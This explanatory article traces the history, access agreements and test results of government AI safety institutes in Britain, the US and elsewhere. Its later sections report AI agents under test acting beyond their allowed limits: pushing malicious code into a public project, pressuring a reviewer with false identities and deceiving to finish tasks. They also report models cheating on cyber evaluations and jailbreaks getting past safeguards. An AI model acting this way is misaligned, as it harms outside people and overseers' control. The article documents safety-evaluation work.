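# AI safety institutes and their renaming

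## What is an AI safety institute, and where did the idea come from?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models and studies the harm they could do. The United Kingdom launched the first one in November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own in the same week. Japan set one up in February 2024 and other governments followed. These bodies are still usually called safety institutes, although the British and American governments have since dropped "safety" from the names of theirs.

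The institutes focus mostly on two risks. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or develop a chemical weapon. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct it. The British institute (UK AISI) started with a broader remit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding policy paper, defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including social and economic harms, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and included both in the institute's scope.

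### What the institutes have in common

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) is the most detailed early account of the model. It treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and describes what they share. All three are technical bodies inside government, built around AI specialists. They focus on the safety of advanced AI, leave the rest of AI policy to other departments, and have no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues thought these traits supported one another. In their view, a small specialist body could attract experts and keep up with the technology, partly because it made no decisions that would have drawn it into politics.

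The work of AI safety institutes can be divided into research, standards and cooperation. Research investigates what models can do and how to make them safer. Standards work turns the findings into guidelines that companies and other governments can adopt. Cooperation includes the institutes' work with companies, academics and each other. Testing is part of all three, since a good test is a piece of research that could become a standard and that governments can share.

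This generalises from very few cases. By the time the study appeared, only the UK had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The US had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute intended to adopt methods from abroad rather than do its own research and development.

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the set of frontier models changes with every major release. Nobody can tell in advance exactly which new models will have dangerous abilities. In a paper on its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it didn't have enough staff to test every model, so it chose them by rough indicators, such as the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be.

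An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. UK AISI described four techniques in the same paper:

- In automated assessments, testers put large sets of questions to a model and score the answers. This is quick and covers a lot of ground, but the reading is shallow.
- In red-teaming, experts in a field such as biology or hacking spend time with the model, probe its abilities and try to break its safeguards.
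- Human uplift studies resemble clinical trials. Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as web search.
- For agent evaluations, testers give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach.

The institute's early subjects included bias. Staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

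Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases a model, while there is still time to add safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Safety Institute in October 2024, describes a pilot scheme for meeting the tight deadlines this involves. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they find something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, and a large jump in capability calls for full red-teaming, which can take several weeks. Even then, a poor score by itself doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because better prompting, extra training or added software may bring it out. The institute concluded that the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

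### Regulators, standards bodies and private evaluators

A first-wave safety institute can only test, report and advise, whereas a regulator can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. The UK government ruled out any role for its institute in deciding regulation or approving releases, and UK AISI called its own work a "secondary check". The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can give orders to the makers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of global turnover.

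An AI safety institute differs less from a standards body. Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical rules by consensus among many parties, which is slow. Araujo and colleagues expected the institutes to speed up that process by contributing tests and expertise. The American institute came closest to being a standards body, since it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. In Britain, standard-setting stayed with a separate AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads.

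Private evaluators were testing AI models before governments were. ARC Evals, a non-profit that later became METR, tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, using methods similar to those the institutes later used. A state body mostly adds secret knowledge, because judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires information about weapons and attackers that governments do not share. It probably also has more leverage, because a government may respond to a company's refusal of a voluntary request by making the request compulsory.

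### From the Foundation Model Taskforce to the institute

The British institute grew out of a programme to promote AI. On 24 April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* focused mainly on economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capability. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement, with the first pilots in public services within six months. They presented safety largely as a condition of public trust, which would in turn help adoption. They modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

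The emphasis had moved toward safety by June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual survey of AI progress, as chair. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reported that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. It also described safety research as a key focus in the run-up to the summit and said AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

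On 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), Hogarth tied the new name to the risks of the most advanced systems. He also wrote that he had arrived to find a department of about 1,500 civil servants with a single frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. The advisory board he put together included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director.

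Hiring was the hardest part. Pay for machine learning researchers had soared, and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023). He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which reached 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by the end of October. This is an odd measure, since it counts work people did before they joined, but it shows how little experience the taskforce started with. The taskforce filled other gaps with partners, including ARC Evals and the security firm Trail of Bits.

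Sunak announced the institute on 26 October and launched it a week later. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations building it, that competition gave them reasons to hurry, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The policy paper added that outsiders had no way to verify companies' results, and that governments could not regulate a technology well until they understood it better. It gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The taskforce's research team moved to the institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed in the department.

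*National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the taskforce's partner organisations, says the body's purpose was the same under all three names. The April announcement is hard to reconcile with that claim, because the body launched at Bletchley had kept only one part of the original programme.

### The testing agreement at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, discussed testing with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for national security,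 safety and societal risks. Governments planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results with one another where they could do so safely.

The statement expresses shared aims, but it does not oblige a company to hand over a model, fix how early or how deeply testers may examine it, or settle what happens if a test goes badly. Hogarth later said the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release, which is a firmer commitment than the text contains. The access promised to the taskforce did not carry over automatically to the institute, and the UK government undertook only to seek the same access for it. Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* that the agreement was voluntary and that Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but wanted to move quickly without laws for the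 time being.

### UK AISI up to early 2025

Published figures for the institute's budget differ. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million until 2030. In the policy paper, £100 million is the initial investment in the taskforce, and the government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the need continued, but did not say how much that funding was. Either way, the institute had far more money than its American counterpart.

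The staff grew quickly from almost nothing. Hogarth (2024), in his *third progress report*, counted 23 technical researchers in February and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The count had passed 30 by May, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield joined Yarin Gal as research directors. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became chief technology officer.

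In 2024, the institute had four research teams. One studied misuse, mainly in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. The others studied effects on individuals and society, systems that act with some autonomy, and how easily users can get round a model's safeguards. Besides this testing, the institute funded work on society's resilience to AI and began to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long used them.

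UK AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, an open-source software library for running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. Testers can use it to give a model tasks, hold a conversation over several turns, equip the model with tools so that it can work as an agent, and have a second model grade the answers. Without shared software, each laboratory and government writes its own, and results become hard to compare. By November, other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, and UK AISI had added dozens of ready-made evaluations.

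The institute also provided the secretariat for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a survey of the evidence chaired by Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, says the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. It stresses that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that much of the detail was too sensitive to publish.

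### The American institute

The US institute (US AISI) had a different origin and far fewer resources. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, and within days his administration announced an institute inside NIST to help carry it out. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Congress passed no law creating US AISI, setting its duties or requiring companies to deal with it.

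The US institute started with $10 million and had about a dozen staff by the autumn of 2024, although most of the leading AI developers are based in the country. NIST was already short of money, and Congress cut its budget after the administration asked for more. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, took charge in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, joined the leadership in April.

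Because US AISI had so few staff, it relied on outside organisations. A consortium founded in February 2024 brought in more than 200 of them, including Anthropic and Microsoft. In July the institute published draft guidance for developers on managing misuse risk, which covered which threats to consider, how to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and how to protect a model from theft. Like NIST guidance in general, it was voluntary. US AISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, but it had not publicly reported any tests by the time Araujo and colleagues finished their study.

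### Early criticisms

Araujo and colleagues recorded opposing criticisms of the institutes' narrow remit. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that testing a model on its own reveals little about its effects in actual use, that developers can game the tests, and that bias and fairness get too little attention. Interest groups in the United States complained that any focus on safety would hold back innovation while China caught up. Araujo and colleagues suggested that the institutes publish their priorities and explain them, which would make the choice of remit more transparent but do little to satisfy either group of critics.

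Another concern was duplication, because standards bodies already existed and each new institute seemed likely to run much the same general tests as the last. Countries could divide the work by specialising, although some overlap may be useful, since one institute can catch what another misses. All the early institutes belonged to rich countries, while China preferred to work through the United Nations.

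The strongest criticism was that an institute with no right of access has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, and that a voluntary arrangement that appears to work can weaken the case for a law. Araujo and colleagues still thought it best, in most countries, to keep testing separate from regulation so that the institutes could concentrate on the science, though they conceded that combining the two in one agency might produce better-informed rules. The British government was by then planning to give its institute a statutory basis, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed.

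## How do the institutes get access to models, and what have their tests found?

A safety institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, because the developer holds the only copies. In Britain and the United States, developers give this access under voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse or delay without breaking the law.

### What the agreements provide

In August 2024, US AISI signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda set out what the parties intend to do and aren't normally legally binding. The companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute would share its findings with the companies and suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with UK AISI. The two institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, model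 access and staff, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of posts by UK AISI, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it extended its testing to models from Google, xAI and Microsoft. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST expected the partnerships to lead to information sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Officials from across the government can join the tests through a task force at CAISI, sometimes in classified settings. According to teiss' *What we know about US stress tests*, CAISI gives priority to what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure and help with chemical or biological weapons. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that companies could not run evaluations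 tied to national security on their own. Apart from goodwill, help with these evaluations is probably the main thing companies get in exchange for access.

UK AISI has a looser set of arrangements. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary collaboration. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards as well as research on society's resilience to AI. Developers can also give it more access than ordinary customers get. For some tests, UK AISI may switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure what the model can do without them.

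The institutes have given companies their findings privately and published some of them. Publication also depends on the government in power. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes ran their first joint tests in the autumn of 2024. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, an early example of a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Each institute ran its own tests before release and gave the results to the developer. The institutes published their reports on 19 November and 18 December, after each model had gone on sale.

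The institutes tested models on biology, cyberattacks and software development, including AI development. In biology, they asked research questions and, for some tasks, gave the model software for working with DNA and protein sequences. The cyberattack tests were self-contained puzzles in which the model had to exploit a weakness in a program or system to find hidden text. In the software tests, the model worked as an agent on programming tasks. To interpret the scores, the institutes compared each model with others already available and, for parts of the biology work, with human experts.

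With the biology software, Claude matched human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and sometimes did better. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, highlighted this result and a test of the model's safeguards. Testers got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to ignore its restrictions. The group called the combination of dangerous abilities and weak safeguards terrible. It is worrying, but handling sequences is only one part of making a biological weapon, and a comparison with experts doesn't show how much the model would help a novice, which takes a human uplift study to measure.

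The results for o1 were more mixed. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that o1 posed cyber risks similar to Claude's but had trouble with reliability and using tools. The trouble with tools may have come partly from the testers' own software. o1 did worse than another OpenAI model at general reasoning and coding, but about as well in biology.

The institutes described the findings as preliminary because their time and resources were limited, and they did not declare either model safe. Two years later, the scores are only of historical interest, but most of the method is still in use: testing before release, comparing with other models, and trying to break the safeguards.

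### GPT-6.2 Astra and the hardest cyber range

The hacking tests have changed the most. UK AISI now uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute responded by building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for the hardest so far.

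The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and its defences followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

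OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, with a median time of about 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. A twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range was not too easy for the models of mid-2026.

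For the first time on its ranges, UK AISI also saw models form hypotheses about the network, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected models to take a lot longer to beat the range. They judged that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale.

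The test conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released product. No security team was watching the network, and an alert one might well notice an intruder who needs 15 hours. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists among the main caveats. Still, nobody had planted the routes that the models found through the hardened network, so this is a much stronger result than solving puzzles.

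### Agents under test act against real people

These tests can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber evaluation. They found that AI agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute made the incident public in August.

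The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

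UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters to measure the most they could do, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some task instructions also led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It also had not set up monitoring that could stop an agent during a run. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly said that detecting such behaviour after the fact would not be enough.

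It is unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The sample is small and the conditions were unusual, so the figures don't measure how often agents would do this in ordinary use. They do show that a model can keep up a deception to complete a task, without any instruction to deceive.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs evaluations and their environments. It restarted most of its testing in the week of 1 October, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

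The developers had also become more cautious. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests. It blamed an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment. Anthropic then suspended external cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, Reuters reported, and had resumed them by the end of August. OpenAI said it would review its conditions for outside testers, including when they may give a model internet access and when they must stop a test, according to CyberScoop.

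### Washington takes a hand in access

In 2024 the developer and the institute settled access between themselves, but in 2026 the White House became a third party. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mainly concerned cybersecurity. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". The government would work with developers on a voluntary framework to give it secure early access to those models for trusted partners. The order expressly barred its use to create a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

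Two people told CNBC that in July the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August. The government can invite developers to have their models' hacking abilities tested before release, but cannot compel them to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting about the tests on 4 August. They did not say what they would measure or how they would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official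 says*). The administration did not publish the framework or give a public start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore had little basis for comparing the American tests with the British ones.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's explanation, which began "Because they're American companies".

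By then, Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The company said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The request also reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). UK AISI could presumably use those models after launch like any other customer, but that would not let it test them before launch or with the filters off.

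The restriction was brief, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reported the reversal but noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

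There is firm evidence that OpenAI has given access since then. Constantin reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, when the model was not yet on sale, and could do so without the cyber safeguards. The evidence for the other two companies is weaker. The December results cover only OpenAI's models, and UK AISI said only that it expected to test models from other laboratories in future. Washington's permission does not oblige a company to share its models, and there is no public confirmation that UK AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

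### How independent can a guest be?

The institutes have published many findings that are unflattering to AI companies, even though critics argue that an institute cannot properly check companies whose goodwill it needs. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet described weak safeguards. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems, and in July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In the incident report, the institute named Anthropic's model as the main offender and admitted its own mistakes. No British or American law required the companies to cooperate with any of this work.

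Published findings can't settle the question, because outsiders don't know what an institute has left out. When Raconteur profiled UK AISI, it found only two detailed evaluations of named models. The institute had also tested 22 models it didn't name, in 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and perform illicit tasks. Every model proved vulnerable. Anonymous results are useful evidence about the industry, but buyers can't use them to decide which product to avoid, and they put little pressure on any one developer. UK AISI has since published far more about named models, especially on cyberattacks.

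The critics have a stronger case on access. Anthropic had a sensible safety reason for suspending outside cyber tests in August, and UK AISI had also stopped its own riskiest tests. But Anthropic, the company being tested, had a say in when testing of its unreleased models could restart. Mythos 5.1 is a clearer example, because UK AISI wanted access to the model, didn't get it, and had no power to require it. Even when a company cooperates fully, the time for testing can be short. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days, which was enough for a dozen attempts on one range but hardly enough for a broad search for unexpected abilities.

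With short or shallow access, testers may miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they know too little about how the model works. Cooperation is an advantage because a willing developer can switch off filters, answer questions and help investigate when something goes wrong. The Zero Energy results depended on that kind of help. A company that complied only because it had to might provide little more than the model.

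Institutes can test open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download them. NIST's list of CAISI's work for 2026 includes assessments of several such models from China, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed the cyber abilities of another, Kimi K3. However, these tests take place after release and mostly cover models that are less capable than the most advanced ones. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

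A legal right of access would help when developers refuse, but it would need to be specific. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means. It is also far from certain that OpenAI and Anthropic would have obeyed a British law requiring access in September 2026, when the White House was asking them to wait.

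## How did the model spread, and what does the international network do?

Within about two years of the Bletchley Park summit, governments including Canada's and Australia's had set up safety institutes or given the job to bodies they already had. Few copied the British model closely. Most spread the work across existing agencies and universities, and none is known to have a budget as large as Britain's. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through an international network that began in November 2024.

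### The bodies compared

Most of the budget figures below come from Araujo and colleagues, and some are start-up sums rather than annual budgets. The testing column relies on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which used the reports of the Network's joint tests to identify what each member did. "None on record" means that those reports don't mention the body running a model, though it may still have done so.

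| Body | Start | Host | Legal basis | Known budget | Tests models itself? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | IPA, a government technology agency | Government decision | ¥380 million (2024 supplementary budget) | Yes, in one joint exercise | Network member, due to grow |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | AI Basic Act | Not known | Yes, in one joint exercise | Network member, working with Japan |
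| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | $37 million (2022) | Yes, in all three joint exercises | Network member and frequent test leader |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal innovation department | Government programme | C$50 million | None on record | Network member, publishing on disclosure |
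| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | Existing state agencies | Government decision, no new legal entity | Not known | Yes, in one joint exercise | Network member, publishing on priorities |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | Government programme | Not known | Took no part in joint exercises | Outside the Network |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Early 2026 | Federal government | Government decision | A$29.9 million | Yes, Australia did so before it had an institute | Network member, newly operating |
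| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act | €46.5 million (set-up) | Yes, in one joint exercise | Network member and regulator |
| Kenya's AI Safety Institute | In the Network since November 2024 | National government | Not known | Not known | None on record | Network member, the only one in Africa |

Japan's institute is more a coordinating body for the whole government than a laboratory. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews policy, and IPA provides the secretariat. The institute has published two guides for people who build or provide AI systems, one on what evaluators should look at and one on red-teaming methods. It also runs working groups with companies on topics such as healthcare and robotics.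 Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

The institute is small for this range of work. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, including people who also held posts elsewhere, compared with more than 200 at UK AISI. In December 2025 the Japanese government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

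The Korean institute, which opened inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), has a firmer legal basis. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute under the science minister. This makes the institute harder to abolish, but it doesn't by itself give Korean testers access to unreleased American models.

Singapore saved time by giving the role of AI safety institute to a university centre that already worked on trustworthy technology. Singapore has since become one of the two most active testers in the Network, along with Britain.

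The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute divides its research between two bodies. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds academics across many countries, runs the institute's independent research programme, while the National Research Council takes on projects that the government chooses. The institute was using the acronym CAISI about seven months before the American body adopted it too, so a 2026 document signed "CAISI" can come from either country.

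France created a coordinating body instead of a new agency. INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, brings together the state's cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The people who run the tests still work for those organisations. Araujo and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that France put more weight on innovation, and wondered whether it would start a "second wave" of institutes that paid as much attention to AI's benefits as to its dangers. They thought this model might appeal to developing countries.

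The Indian government announced its AI safety institute as a hub that would work through universities and other partner institutions, with an emphasis on Indian languages and conditions. It also presented the institute as useful to the Global South. The hub structure suits a large country with many research centres, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for a particular piece of work.

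Australia, by contrast, joined the Network as a founding member and sent its Department of Industry, Science and Resources to a meeting in Vancouver before it announced an institute in November 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute* puts the budget at A$29.9 million. By May 2026, a comment article, QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), had called for as much as A$100 million a year.

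### From Seoul to San Diego

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, leaders of the European Union and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) adopted a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Six months later, their institutes and offices met in San Francisco to launch the network. Kenya also joined, but Germany and Italy did not take seats of their own.

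Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed in their *Mission Statement* (2024) to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had to share anything specific.

The founders opened the Network to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so Australia and the EU AI Office could take part. The AI Office is a regulator, but it also has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models as one of its main tasks and already had a technical dialogue with US AISI. Without it, the Network would have lacked the body that deals with these models for the whole EU market. Kenya's participation served the aim of inclusion, and its staff brought expertise in Kiswahili.

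India is not among the ten members. The fact that it had no institute when the Network began can't fully explain this, because Australia joined without one. The membership has not changed since the launch, even though the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group changed its name to reflect its "evolving priorities" and to help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology. British officials also linked this work to public trust, and that trust to the adoption of AI.

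The American account emphasized national interests more openly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credited CAISI with founding the Network. It said CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for US interests there. Britain and the United States can both support better measurement, but they may disagree about its purpose.

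### Three joint testing exercises

The members had tested models together three times by then. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of standard questions. The American institute ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second exercise, in February 2025, had one part on cybersecurity and another on whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language part, which Singapore led. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore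 gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers then checked both the answers and the third model's judgments.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. They worked best on intellectual property and worst against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The automated judge disagreed with the human checkers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was almost 19% in Japanese, so the problem wasn't limited to languages with little training data.

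These results are only indicative. The institutes scored a single run for each language, most languages had few checkers, and a translated prompt can sound odd enough to change how a model responds.

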